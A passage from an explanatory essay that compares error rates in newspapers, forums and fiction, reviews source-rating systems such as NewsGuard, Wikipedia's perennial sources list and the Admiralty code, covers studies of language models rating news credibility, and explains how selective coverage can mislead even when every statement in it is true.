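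It is hard to square "almost always" with an error in every other story, but the two figures measure different things. Suppose that a story makes 30 claims that a source could check, and that each is wrong with the same probability e, independently of the others. The share of stories with at least one error is then

1 − (1 − e)³⁰

and this equals 0.48 when e is about 2.2 per cent. With 20 claims per story e would be 3.2 per cent, and with 50 it would be 1.3 per cent. Errors probably cluster in the worst stories, which would make the true rate higher. Maier's sources reported 1.36 errors per story when misleading statements are included, so with 30 claims the rate could be as high as 4.5 per cent. The number of claims is a guess, but on any reasonable guess a single claim in these newspapers was right at least nineteen times in twenty, or close to it.

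The claim that readers can almost always believe a newspaper is therefore true of individual facts but not of whole articles. An assistant that takes one date from a news story will usually be right, but if it summarises the story in detail, it has a fair chance of passing on a mistake.

Editorial review doesn't remove these errors. American papers have traditionally had at least two full-time editors read a story before it goes to print, so most of the errors in Maier's sample had got past them. An editor who wasn't at the interview can't tell whether a source was misquoted. When sources explained why an error had happened, they most often said the reporter didn't understand the subject, and an editor may not understand it either.

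People named in a story are imperfect judges of its accuracy because they have reputations to protect, and an earlier study found that reporters often insisted a disputed story was right. The people named may also miss errors in the parts that aren't about them. The Irish researchers avoided the first problem by checking 54 newspaper items themselves and found only 25 free of error, so people protecting their reputations can't fully explain the high error rates.

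Some of the differences between countries may come from how readily sources report errors. Porlezza and colleagues repeated the survey with five newspapers each in Switzerland and Italy. Sources found factual errors in 60 per cent of the Swiss stories and 52 per cent of the Italian ones, though only 154 of 1,000 Italians replied. *Credibility and the Media as a Political Institution* (Blach-Ørsten and Burkal, 2014) reports objective errors in 14.1 per cent of Danish stories. Danish journalists may be more careful than Swiss ones, but Swiss sources also seem to report even small errors, since they trusted their newspapers more than American sources did and rated the errors as milder.

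Printed corrections are a poor guide to a newspaper's accuracy because they leave out nearly all of its mistakes. Maier later compared the errors that sources had found with the corrections that newspapers published, and Slate gives the title of his paper as "Tip of the Iceberg: Published Corrections Represent Two Percent of Factual Errors in Newspapers".

All of these surveys predate AI-written news. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) used an AI-writing detector to check 186,000 articles published by about 1,500 American newspapers in the summer of 2025. The detector flagged 9.1 per cent as wholly or partly AI-generated. In the paper's factual check, 41 per cent of the articles labelled AI-generated contained hallucinations, meaning claims that an AI had made up. That was 8.2 times the rate for articles labelled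 human-written, which implies a rate of about 5 per cent for the latter.

The 5 per cent can't be compared with Maier's 48, because Maier's figure includes misspelt names and bad headlines, which aren't hallucinations. Comparing newspapers within the study is more useful. Those with a circulation above 100,000 had AI writing in 1.7 per cent of their articles, and smaller ones in 9.3 per cent. Of 200 flagged articles that the researchers read, only seven disclosed the use of AI. The detector can be wrong about a given article, but its error rate on news is far too low to explain these numbers. An assistant that trusts every newspaper because editors review its articles is now trusting some articles that, judging by what was published, no editor checked properly.

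### Forums

Forums vary much more in accuracy than newspapers, and the methods for checking them vary more too. One of the most favourable results comes from a mailing list for people with breast cancer. *Accuracy and self correction of information received from an internet breast cancer list* (Esquivel, Meric-Bernstam and Bernstam, 2006) found that ten of 4,600 messages posted over about four months were false or misleading. Other members corrected seven of the ten, on average within about four and a half hours.

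An error rate of 0.22 per cent would be very low for a newspaper, but this rate is per message, and many messages on a support list presumably offer sympathy or thanks and make no medical claim. The speed of the corrections is more impressive. These members had a strong interest in getting the facts right, and many had been through the treatments themselves, so they did some of the checking that a publisher would otherwise do.

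Programming forums look far less reliable. In *Are Code Examples on an Online Q&A Forum Reliable?*, Zhang and colleagues (2018) examined 217,818 posts on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. They used a large collection of existing software to work out how programmers normally use common functions, for example by closing a file after reading it. They then searched the posts for code that departed from those patterns in ways that could cause a crash or waste memory, and found possible misuse in 31 per cent of the posts. Answers that the questioner had accepted, or that other users had voted for, were not necessarily better.

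That figure probably understates how accurate the explanations are. Someone explaining how to read a file may leave out the line that closes it to keep the example short, and the explanation is still correct. But a programmer who pastes the example into a working system copies the fault too, and she can't tell from the votes that it's there.

The two rates differ by a factor of about 140, and much of that difference comes from what the researchers counted. Even so, "potentially trustworthy" covers both sites, so an assistant can't use the category to tell a forum whose members catch most of the bad advice within hours from one where the popular answers have the same faults as the rest.

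### Fiction

Fiction isn't presented as fact, so an accuracy rate wouldn't mean much for it, but psychologists have tested whether readers pick up errors from it. Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003), in *Learning facts from fiction*, gave volunteers short stories in which characters made claims about the world, some correct and some wrong. On a later general knowledge test, volunteers who had read a wrong claim were more likely to give it as an answer. Reading the stories also made people more likely to think they had known the facts all along.

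The volunteers knew they were reading fiction but still picked up its false claims. They also learned from the correct facts, which is presumably why people don't treat everything in a novel as false. A historical novel can teach someone a lot about the Napoleonic wars. But once a reader has forgotten where a detail came from, she can't discount it. An assistant has the documents and their addresses in front of it when it answers, so it has less excuse for ignoring a detail's source than a person who read the story last month.

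### Texts without a named author

Anonymous texts include some very good work. In 2008 someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto published a nine-page paper describing Bitcoin, a form of digital money that needs no bank. Computers on a network record payments in batches called blocks, and each new block takes a lot of computation to produce. Anyone who wants to undo a payment has to rebuild the chain of blocks from that point and overtake everyone else. Nakamoto shows that if the attacker produces the next block with probability q, and the honest computers with a larger probability p, an attacker who is z blocks behind will ever catch up with probability

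(q/p)ᶻ

An attacker with a tenth of the computing power who is six blocks behind has a (0.1/0.9)⁶ chance of catching up, or about one in 530,000. The Bitcoin network started running in January 2009 and still works on this principle, though nobody has established who Nakamoto is.

A century earlier, William Gosset, a brewer at Guinness, published a method for drawing conclusions from small samples under the name "Student" because his employer restricted what its staff could publish. Statisticians still use the method, which they call Student's t-test. The journal's editor knew who he was, so the paper went through editorial review even though its readers didn't know the author's name. Similarly, The Economist prints most of its articles without bylines but takes responsibility for them as a publication. It would be odd to call these sources unattributed, but an assistant that looked only for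 a personal name would reject them.

These examples don't show that anonymous texts are usually sound, because people remember Nakamoto and Student for being right, and nobody keeps a list of the anonymous papers that were nonsense. The two papers were believable because others could check the mathematics, as they could with the 4chan proof, and in Bitcoin's case could also run the software. Unsupported claims by the same author deserve much less trust. For example, Nakamoto's profile on one website described a 37-year-old man living in Japan, which many people who accept the paper's equations doubt.

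Without a name, a reader loses most of Goldman's evidence about a speaker, but the claim is less likely to be true only if anonymous authors are wrong more often about that kind of claim. They may well be when they make accusations, since anonymity lets them avoid the legal risk. But someone who describes an embarrassing illness has an ordinary reason to leave out a name, and the women on the breast cancer list would have been just as accurate under pseudonyms.

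## How do other rating systems sort sources, and do they agree?

Historians, intelligence officers, Wikipedia's editors and rating companies graded sources before Ahdritz and Kleiman proposed their three categories. Few measure reliability directly, because counting true and false claims is slow. They mostly grade traits that should accompany reliability, such as how close a witness was to the event or whether a newspaper regularly prints corrections.

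### Historians and intelligence officers

Historians judge sources by a method called source criticism. Leopold von Ranke made it famous in 1824, when he published a separate volume of criticism of the sources for his first book. Historians who use it ask whether a document is genuine, who made it, how soon after the event they made it, and what they stood to gain. They rank records made close to the event above later retellings, and they treat two accounts as separate evidence only if neither drew on the other.

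Textbooks also distinguish relics (traces of the past, such as a fingerprint) from narratives (people's accounts of it), and they give more weight to relics. A girder with the foundry's date cast into it would be a relic of the footbridge, while the stranger's web page is a late narrative. Many texts are both, so in source criticism a document's grade depends on what it is used to study. The story about Clara is worthless as a narrative about the institute's budget, but as a relic it is excellent evidence of how GPT-4o imitates fan fiction.

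Nineteenth-century handbooks turned the method into rules. Under one rule, historians can't settle a disagreement by siding with the majority of accounts unless those accounts pass critical analysis. Another lets historians trust a whole text if outside evidence confirms parts of it and nobody can check the rest. This second rule is lenient, since a careful forger would get the checkable parts right.

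Military intelligence needs a quicker system, so NATO forces use the Admiralty code, which rates every report with a letter for its source and a number for its content.

| Source | Information |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
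| F: reliability cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

The officer bases the letter on the informant's record and the number on how well the report fits other intelligence, and should choose each independently. The stranger's footbridge page might get F3, because nobody knows how accurate the site is and its date, 1926, fits the maps. If the page had given 1826, it would be F5. The 4chan proof was F6 for anyone who couldn't follow it, and something like F1 after mathematicians had checked it.

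F means that the officer has no basis for a grade, which is normal with a new informant, so it does not rank below E. The code's main weakness is that its words have no agreed probabilities, so one officer may give a B where another would give a C. An officer can also mistake a copied report for confirmation and wrongly give a 1.

### Wikipedia's list

Since 2018 the volunteers who edit the English Wikipedia have kept a public list, called the perennial sources list, of the sources they argue about most. It has five classes. The Times of London and Al Jazeera are "generally reliable". National Review and Salon are "marginally reliable", a class defined as "no consensus, unclear, or additional considerations apply". Daily Kos and The Federalist are "generally unreliable", along with sites that publish users' own content, such as Amazon reviews. The two lowest classes are "deprecated" and "blacklisted".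 Editors generally may not cite deprecated sources, which now include Grokipedia. Blacklisted sources are ones that people have persistently abused, usually by planting links to them.

A rating begins as a dispute on a public noticeboard, where editors argue about how well the source meets Wikipedia's guideline. They sometimes hold a formal request for comment. An editor then assesses what consensus there is, and the discussion stays in the archive, where anyone can read it. In February 2017, the Daily Mail became the first source deprecated this way. Editors who wanted the ban pointed to poor fact-checking, sensationalism and fabrication, and some opponents replied that the paper was reliable on certain subjects.

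The classes are defaults, and some sources have different ratings for different subjects or periods. Editors still need to check a source that has a good rating, and they may still cite a deprecated site for an uncontroversial description of itself. Editors of each language edition also judge sources separately. The Persian Wikipedia relies heavily on Iranian state media, which the English Wikipedia classes as deprecated.

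### Scores for news sites

NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, has its staff judge each site against nine criteria. A site gets either all or none of the points for each criterion.

| NewsGuard's criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Does not repeatedly publish false or egregiously misleading content | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Corrects errors effectively | 12.5 |
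| Handles the difference between news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Clearly labels advertising | 7.5 |
| Reveals who is in charge, including conflicts of interest | 5 |
| Names its writers, with contact or biographical details | 5 |

Researchers usually use the score to label a site either reliable or unreliable. *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search*, for instance, counts a site as reliable if it scores 60 or more. A site that failed the two largest criteria and passed the other seven would score exactly 60 and count as reliable even though it repeatedly published falsehoods, though perhaps no real site has that profile. Much of the score is for conduct that makes errors less likely or easier to trace, so a score of 60 doesn't mean that 60 per cent of a site's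 claims are true.

Media Bias/Fact Check, a website founded by Dave Van Zandt, rates political bias and factual reporting separately. The factual rating has six levels, from Very High to Very Low, and depends on an outlet's failed fact checks, the quality of its sourcing, its transparency and how much it leaves out. *Customized large language models can outperform Community Notes in correcting misinformation* (2024) reproduces the site's definitions, which cap the rating of any outlet that reputable third parties have identified as overt propaganda or a hate group.

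The site also publishes an overall credibility rating of High, Medium or Low. *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) lists the rating's components as factual accuracy, bias, and traffic or longevity. Accurate sites therefore start at a disadvantage if they are partisan, or if they are new and have few readers. That may be sensible for someone choosing a newspaper, but readership is weak evidence of whether a single date on a page is correct.

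### OpenAI's labellers in 2021

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues built an early web assistant, described in *WebGPT* (2021), by training OpenAI's GPT-3 to search the web, quote passages and write answers with references. They hired contractors to compare pairs of answers to the same question. For each answer, a contractor rated the trustworthiness of the references it relied on, then marked how well each claim was supported. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or it was common knowledge. The contractor then gave the pair an overall rating, and the instructions listed unsupported information first among the things to consider.

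The labellers did not have to check whether the claims were true, because Nakano and colleagues thought independent research would be too difficult and subjective, and a comparison already took about ten minutes. Two labellers agreed on which answer was better 73 per cent of the time, counting half an agreement when one chose a tie and the other preferred an answer.

Training used only the overall rating, so the trust ratings could affect the model only by influencing a labeller's final preference. A model trained this way learns to cite pages that labellers find convincing, so the quality of its sources depends on how well labellers judge pages. The researchers checked the contractors' work during a paid trial. They also completed about 100 comparisons themselves and agreed with the labellers 74 per cent of the time. But researchers and labellers can agree on an answer and both be wrong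 about the pages behind it. The software also removed results from Reddit and Quora, but only to stop the model from copying answers there, since most of the questions came from Reddit.

### What three categories lose

The table below sorts the grades of each system by Ahdritz and Kleiman's definitions. The fit is rough, particularly for the numerical scores.

| System | Trustworthy | Potentially trustworthy | Objectively untrustworthy |
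|---|---|---|---|
| Source criticism | Genuine record from near the event | Late or interested account | Fiction, or a document of unknown origin |
| Admiralty code, source grade | A, B | C, D, E | F, if the source is unknown |
| Wikipedia's list | Generally reliable | All four other classes | No equivalent |
| NewsGuard | 60 to 100 | Below 60 | No equivalent |
| Media Bias/Fact Check, factual reporting | Very High, High, Mostly Factual | Mixed, Low, Very Low | No equivalent |
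| WebGPT's labellers | Reliable reference | Less reliable reference | No equivalent |

The middle column contains many of the sources. The bottom category is for fiction and unattributed text, so a site with a known publisher can't be placed there, no matter how much of its content is made up. Infowars, which Wikipedia has both deprecated and blacklisted, is therefore in the same category as National Review and a forum about dishwashers. Most of the distinctions these systems draw are between sources that the three-way scheme treats alike.

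An assistant that knows only a source's category can't tell how much that source should change its estimate. In the footbridge example, the catalogue's report shifted the odds far more than the stranger's page did. A reliability score would help if somebody had worked out how scores translate into error rates.

The three-way scheme also has no category for sources that raters disagree about. Wikipedia's "no consensus" label describes the raters as much as the source, and an F in the Admiralty code means the rater doesn't know how reliable the source is. An assistant should treat both cases differently from a source known to mix good and bad claims. It should check a mixed source's claim against a second source, but if the source is simply unfamiliar, it might do better to find out who runs the site. The three-way scheme instead puts unattributed texts in the lowest category, which counts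 ignorance about a source against it.

The Admiralty code also has a separate grade for information, which the other systems mostly lack. Britannica's statement that Mendeleev was the 17th child in his family would get something like B5, because the source is usually reliable but the claim is improbable given what other biographers say. Someone grading only the source would have to record the statement as trustworthy. WebGPT's labellers came closest to the code. They judged references and then individual claims, though they judged a claim partly by its reference.

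### How far the raters agree

In *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023) compared six sets of ratings that together covered 11,520 news sites. NewsGuard had rated 8,178 sites, Media Bias/Fact Check 3,216, and Ad Fontes Media 283. At Ad Fontes, politically balanced groups of at least three analysts score individual articles. Another set had 60 ratings from eight professional fact-checkers, and Lasser and other researchers had compiled 4,767 ratings from existing lists of problem sites. The sixth set was the Iffy index, a list of 1,388 unreliable sites. Lin and colleagues put every set on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

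They then calculated the correlation between each pair of sets, using the sites both had rated. A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.86. Most pairs agreed substantially, though a correlation of 0.32 is weak. The table gives some of the ratings and the combined score Lin and colleagues calculated.

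| Site | NewsGuard | Media Bias/Fact Check | Ad Fontes | Fact-checkers | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago Tribune | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| New York Times | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Common Dreams | not shown | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| Fox News | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Breitbart | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Before It's News | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.06 |

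The raters agree more on how sources rank than on what scores to give them. If the pass mark is 0.60, the Chicago Tribune passes easily with three of the raters and just fails with the fact-checkers. Media Bias/Fact Check gives Common Dreams, a left-wing news site, a respectable score, but the fact-checkers, who were rating how much they trusted each site, give it a very low one. The fact-checkers scored 80 per cent of their sites below 0.60, while Ad Fontes scored 29 per cent of its sites below that mark. Part of that gap comes from the choice of sites, since two thirds of the fact-checkers' sites were hyperpartisan or fake.

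To get one score per site, Lin and colleagues had to deal with the gaps, because most sites had ratings from only some of the six. They trained a program to predict each missing rating from the ratings that did exist. Then they used principal component analysis, which looks for the single weighted sum

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

that best separates the sites. Each x is a site's score in one set of ratings, and the method picks the weights w, whose squares must add up to 1, so that s varies as much as possible from site to site. If the sets all tracked one underlying quality, this sum would capture nearly all the variation among them. It captured 68 per cent. Sixteen unrelated sets would have given about 6 per cent, and Lin and colleagues had 16, because three of the six raters supplied more than one kind of score. If every pair of sets had the same correlation r, the share would be (1 +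 15r)/16, so 68 per cent corresponds to an r of about 0.66.

That figure somewhat overstates how much the raters agree. Six of the 16 sets are averages or minimums of other scores in the collection, and an average is bound to agree with the scores used to calculate it. Lin and colleagues also tried several ways of filling the gaps and kept the version with the highest average correlation. The pairwise figures of 0.32 to 0.86 are better evidence of agreement because they come from the original ratings, with no gaps filled.

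Wikipedia's list was not among the six. A quick comparison suggests it would fit reasonably well but not perfectly. The Daily Caller has a higher combined score than Daily Kos (0.47 versus 0.41), yet Wikipedia deprecates the Daily Caller and puts Daily Kos one class higher.

### Agreement and accuracy

Lin and colleagues conclude that the better-rated sites may really be better. As with Goldman's guru and his followers, the raters' agreement is stronger evidence for this if they reached their views independently.

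Some of these ratings are not independent. The Iffy index consists of sites that Media Bias/Fact Check rates low on credibility, so the two reflect nearly the same judgments. Their scores can still differ widely, because Lin and colleagues gave the top score of 1 to every site that wasn't on the Iffy index. One such site, whatdoesitmean.com, got 0.11 from Media Bias/Fact Check. This overlap matters when researchers use one set of ratings to check another. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), a study of notes that people and language models attach to misleading posts on X, graded the sources in those notes with Media Bias/Fact Check. It then repeated the analysis with Lin and colleagues' combined score as a robustness check, noting that this score includes Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, which makes the second analysis only partly independent of the first.

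Raters who work independently can still make the same mistake if they look for the same things. For example, if several raters reward bylines, a corrections page and a statement of ownership, someone who invents news can add all three to a site in an afternoon, and the raters will agree that it looks sound. Combining their scores doesn't help, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge, because it cancels only the errors that the raters don't share.

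Failed fact checks are more direct evidence, but fact-checkers pick claims that look doubtful and matter to many people. A large newspaper may fail five checks in a year and still publish a hundred thousand correct claims, while a small blog may have failed none because no fact-checker noticed it. A better test would sample claims at random from sites with high and low ratings and check them as researchers have done with newspapers. Until someone does that on a large scale, the ratings are informed opinions about reliability. Even then, a single rating for a whole site would not show that poor sites often reprint good agency reports.

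### Language models as raters

A language model can rate any site in seconds, and several teams have tested how good these ratings are. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, gave six models the homepage text of 2,286 news sites and asked whether each site was reliable. NewsGuard considered 1,188 of the sites reliable. Depending on the model, the models agreed with NewsGuard on 85 to 97 per cent of the unreliable sites. They did worse on the reliable sites. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick called 35 per cent of them unreliable, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 32 per cent.

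An "unreliable" rating from such a model is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds. At Llama 4 Maverick's rate, it multiplies the odds that NewsGuard would fail the site by less than 3 (at most 0.97/0.35), while a "reliable" rating multiplies the odds that NewsGuard would pass it by at least 4 (0.65/0.15). The models had even more trouble with the middle of the scale. Of the sites that Media Bias/Fact Check gives Medium credibility, the same two models called about three quarters unreliable. An assistant that did the same would reject much of what the three-way scheme calls potentially trustworthy.

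The models could apparently rate a site without reading its homepage. When Loru and colleagues gave them only a web address, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash had an F1-score of 0.78 against NewsGuard's ratings, compared with 0.86 when it had the full page. (F1-scores penalise both false alarms and misses, and 1 is perfect.) GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 with the address alone and 0.79 with the page. So most of the rating came from what the model had already learned about the outlet. The models also listed words as influences on their verdicts, such as "local news" for reliable sites and "deep state" and the names of Trump and Biden for unreliable ones. These lists are weaker evidence than the address-only test, because a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer. The models were most often wrong about right-leaning sites that NewsGuard considers reliable.

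Loru and colleagues had 50 volunteers rate Italian news sites by reading the homepage and up to two articles, and their ratings were not meaningfully related to NewsGuard's. The volunteers focused on tone and good writing and seldom considered who owned the site, whereas Gemini 2.0 Flash, following the same steps, ranked ownership near the top. NewsGuard also scores ownership, so the model may have matched NewsGuard more closely partly because it had learned similar criteria.

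In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, Yang and Menczer (2023) later expanded their audit to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. They gave the models only each site's domain name and asked for a credibility score from 0 to 1, or −1 if they didn't know the site. All nine models rated 3,077 of the 7,523 sites. On those, the average rank correlation was 0.79 between two models, but only 0.50 between a model and the combined expert scores from Lin and colleagues.

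Larger models more often reported a site as unfamiliar, and smaller ones made more outright errors. Five of the nine misidentified aldf.com, which belongs to the American Lyme Disease Foundation, as the site of the Animal Legal Defense Fund, whose address is aldf.org. Yang and Menczer suspect that the models summarise descriptions of each outlet from their training data, and that their ratings agree because much of that data is shared.

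The two correlations fit that explanation. If the models had nothing in common except what they shared with the experts, two of them would correlate with each other at about 0.50 × 0.50, or 0.25. The real figure is more than three times as high, so they share a great deal that the experts don't. This makes a panel of models much less useful than it looks. When n raters correlate with one another at c and with the experts at e, the average of their rankings correlates with the experts at

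e ÷ √[(1 + (n − 1)c)/n]

For nine models with e at 0.50, this gives 0.87 if c is 0.25 but only 0.55 if c is 0.79, so in the second case asking eight more models adds almost nothing.

These models are all several generations old, and newer ones may rate better. Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026), in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, tested three open models, including OpenAI's GPT-oss-120b, on 47 American and German outlets. The models' credibility ratings correlated with Media Bias/Fact Check's at 0.80 to 0.93. But these outlets were prominent enough to appear in opinion surveys, which makes them an easier test than Yang and Menczer's thousands of sites. GPT-oss-120b also mentioned Media Bias/Fact Check 88 times when explaining its ratings, though the prompts never named it. Wenzel Neves and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the models assessed the outlets or reproduced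 memorized ratings. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), which ran a similar comparison on models that also process images, treats a match with Media Bias/Fact Check as agreement with one contested professional standard.

A remembered rating is still useful to an assistant because somebody assessed the outlet. It doesn't help with the stranger's website about the footbridge, which no rating company has assessed.

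## Is a biased source an inaccurate one?

In a footnote to their definition of a trustworthy source, Ahdritz and Kleiman say that such a source may have a general ideological bias or cover events selectively, as long as readers can expect the facts it states to be accurate. Ideological bias is a steady lean towards one political or moral outlook in what a source selects, stresses or concludes. A socialist weekly and a free-market magazine could therefore both be trustworthy, while an apolitical newsletter might not be, because its writers are careless with numbers.

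The footnote suits the benchmark, which asks for single figures such as an agency's budget. It is less useful to a user who wants to know how common something is, because a source can lead that user to the wrong answer even if every sentence it publishes is true.

### Falsehood, wording, selection and conclusions

Suppose a new drug fails its trial. An outlet that reports a success has made a false statement, which anyone can check against the results. An outlet that writes "the company's troubled pill stumbled again" reports the result correctly but uses loaded wording. An outlet that doesn't report the failure, but covered the same company's successful trial last month, is being selective. An outlet that reports the failure accurately, then argues that the state should take over drug research, has drawn a slanted conclusion.

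Bias lowers a source's reliability only when it leads to false statements. An assistant can fairly easily restate loaded wording in plain words, and it can present a conclusion as the outlet's opinion. Selective coverage is much harder to deal with, because the assistant can't tell from what an outlet published which stories it left out.

Wording and omission often go together. In February 2021 the New York Times published an article about the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, defending Alexander, accepted that the article made no false statements but objected to its wording and to the relevant facts it left out. Assistant Village Idiot (2021), in *More on Slate Star Codex*, quotes his complaint that "you could make anything sound shady with this exact same rhetorical toolkit". Aaronson was not neutral, but if he was right, a fact-checker would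 have found no errors in the article.

### Twenty drug trials

Suppose 20 drug trials finish in a year, and 10 succeed and 10 fail. An outlet that favours the industry covers nine of the successes and one of the failures. All ten stories are accurate, but a reader who sees only these stories will infer that 90 per cent of trials succeed, when the true figure is 50 per cent.

If a user asks whether one of the drugs passed its trial, an assistant can safely rely on this outlet. If the user asks how often new drugs pass, the assistant would do better with a less accurate outlet that covered every trial. An outlet that reported all 20 results but got one in ten wrong at random would, on average, report ten successes.

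A reader who knows the outlet's habits can undo the bias. The outlet covers 90 per cent of successes and 10 per cent of failures, so she divides each count by its reporting rate:

successes = 9 ÷ 0.90 = 10

failures = 1 ÷ 0.10 = 10

The correction is fragile because it depends heavily on the coverage rate she assumes for failures. If she thinks the outlet covers 20 per cent of failures, she will infer that there were five and that 67 per cent of trials succeed. If she thinks it covers 5 per cent, she will infer 20 failures and a success rate of 33 per cent. The result also depends on luck. An outlet that gives each of ten failures a one in ten chance of coverage will miss all ten about 35 per cent of the time, and she will then infer that there were no failures.

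A complete list of the trials helps more. If she knows there were 20, she knows ten are missing. The outlet skips failures nine times as often as successes, so if the two were equally common to begin with, she should expect about nine of the missing ten to be failures.

Something very similar has happened in medicine. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared journal articles on 12 antidepressants with the records of the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency had judged 38 of 74 trials positive, and all but one of those were published. Of the other 36, only three were published as plainly negative, 11 were published in a way that, in Turner's view, made them look positive, and 22 were not published. So 94 per cent of the published trials looked successful, compared with 51 per cent in the agency's records. An assistant that had read all of the journal articles would still have been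 wrong about how often the drugs beat a placebo in trials.

### Filtered evidence

*Filtered evidence* is evidence that someone has selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI and rationality, imagines a clever arguer whose job is to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond. The law forbids him to lie, but he can leave things out. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, and boxes with diamonds are more likely to have one. If the buyer has to raise her estimate of the chance of a diamond for every true sign he mentions, an arguer with enough signs to choose from can make her believe anything.

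Yudkowsky's answer is that she has learned more than the fact that the box has a blue stamp. She has also learned that a man with a motive chose to tell her so, and she has to take both into account. He illustrates this with a coin that comes up heads either two thirds or one third of the time, with both equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. The probability that the coin favours heads could now be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose those flips. Bayes' rule gives these answers for three possible methods:

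| How the speaker chose what to report | Probability that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|
| Picked three flips before looking, then reported how they landed | 0.89 |
| Looked for any three heads and reported those | 0.59 |
| Reported every head | 0.06 |

If the speaker picked the three flips beforehand, each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, bringing them to 8 to 1. If he went looking for three heads to report, they are weak evidence, because even a coin that favours tails gives at least three heads in ten flips about 70 per cent of the time. If he reported every head, the other seven flips must have been tails.

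In a comment under the essay, Yudkowsky adds that the buyer's estimate should rise while the arguer keeps producing signs and drop sharply when he stops, because she then knows he has no more. For example, a website devoted to the dangers of a food additive presumably lists the best evidence its writers could find. If that evidence is two weak studies, the page is mild evidence that the additive is safe.

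He also warns against using the idea to dismiss every unwelcome argument. A blue stamp is still evidence, and someone who already knows the best arguments for her own side can't assume the speaker has hidden others.

Courts deal with filtering by hearing two opposed advocates, on the theory that one of them will have a motive to present each piece of evidence. The same approach can work for the drug trials. Suppose a second outlet dislikes the industry and covers 90 per cent of failures and 10 per cent of successes. If the two outlets choose their stories independently, the chance that at least one covers a given trial is 1 − 0.1 × 0.9, or 91 per cent, whether the trial succeeded or failed. A reader who follows both and counts each trial once will see about nine successes and nine failures. If the second outlet instead favoured the industry as much as the first, the two would together cover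 99 per cent of successes and 19 per cent of failures, for an apparent success rate of 84 per cent. So when a question is about how common something is, an assistant may learn more from a source with the opposite lean than from another good source with the same one.

The economist Robin Hanson commented that people really want to know which filters doctors, lawyers, parents and others typically apply. For most news outlets, nobody has measured the reporting rates, so a reader usually knows which way an outlet leans but not how much to correct for it.

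### Does the media lie?

Scott Alexander made a related argument about news in two essays from 2022. In "Bounded Distrust" he imagines a liberal who doesn't trust Fox News and sees it report a mass shooting at Yankee Stadium, with live pictures. He argues that she should believe the report because Fox doesn't invent events like that, though it may slant their political meaning. Readers who know which kinds of dishonesty a source avoids can learn a great deal from it, even if they dislike it.

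"The Media Very Rarely Lies" goes further, arguing that outlets are often misleading but very rarely make up facts, as Alexander summarizes it in Astral Codex Ten's *Sorry, I Still Think I Am Right About The Media*. He says outlets concentrate on the true facts that suit them and ignore others that would contradict those facts or add context, and he applies this to both the New York Times and the conspiracy site Infowars. If he is right, a campaign against misinformation can't achieve much by removing false statements. Someone has to decide which context is missing, and their politics will affect that decision.

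Readers of Astral Codex Ten proposed many counterexamples. One of the most obvious is Infowars itself. Its owner, Alex Jones, told his audience for years that the 2012 Sandy Hook school shooting in Connecticut was a hoax. Courts ordered him to pay the victims' families more than a billion dollars. But he lost by default after failing to hand over evidence, and readers disagreed about how much a default judgment proves.

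Whether Jones lied matters less to an assistant than to Alexander, whose thesis is about honesty and can be true of a source that is often wrong. The shooting happened whatever Jones believed, and a source that sincerely reports false things is no more reliable than one that makes them up. The errors that surveys find in ordinary newspapers are a milder example, since presumably almost none were lies.

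Another objection is that a reporter may write "there is no evidence that the treatment works" while knowing that some evidence exists but thinking it poor. The reporter would probably call this shorthand, but the sentence is literally false, and such sentences are common enough that "very rarely" may be an understatement.

*On Bounded Distrust*, a reply by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, accepts Alexander's core idea but says that applying it is hard. Mowshowitz calls the skill "anti-inductive", meaning that a pattern tends to stop working once people rely on it. If everyone knows that a network never invents quotations but does quote unreliable people, the network can find an unreliable person to say whatever it wants said. Hanania, in *Why the Media is Honest and Good*, considers Alexander's defense of the press too mild and ranks the American press among the most honest institutions, despite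 its serious flaws.

Alexander's rule seems safest for public events with many witnesses, such as a shooting in a stadium. It is much less useful for claims about causes or what experts think, where a source can be very inaccurate without inventing anything.

### True stories about vaccines

Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, compared the effects of flagged falsehoods and other discouraging stories during the US COVID-19 vaccination campaign. In two initial experiments, a total of 18,725 volunteers saw vaccine stories and said how likely they were to get vaccinated. False stories lowered their intention to get vaccinated. But the best predictor of a story's effect was how strongly it implied that vaccines are a health risk, as VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation* explains, and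 true stories can imply that too.

Next, the researchers used crowd workers' ratings and machine learning to predict the effect of 13,206 vaccine-related links that had circulated on Facebook in early 2021. They combined each prediction with the number of times people had seen the link. In outline, for any group of links,

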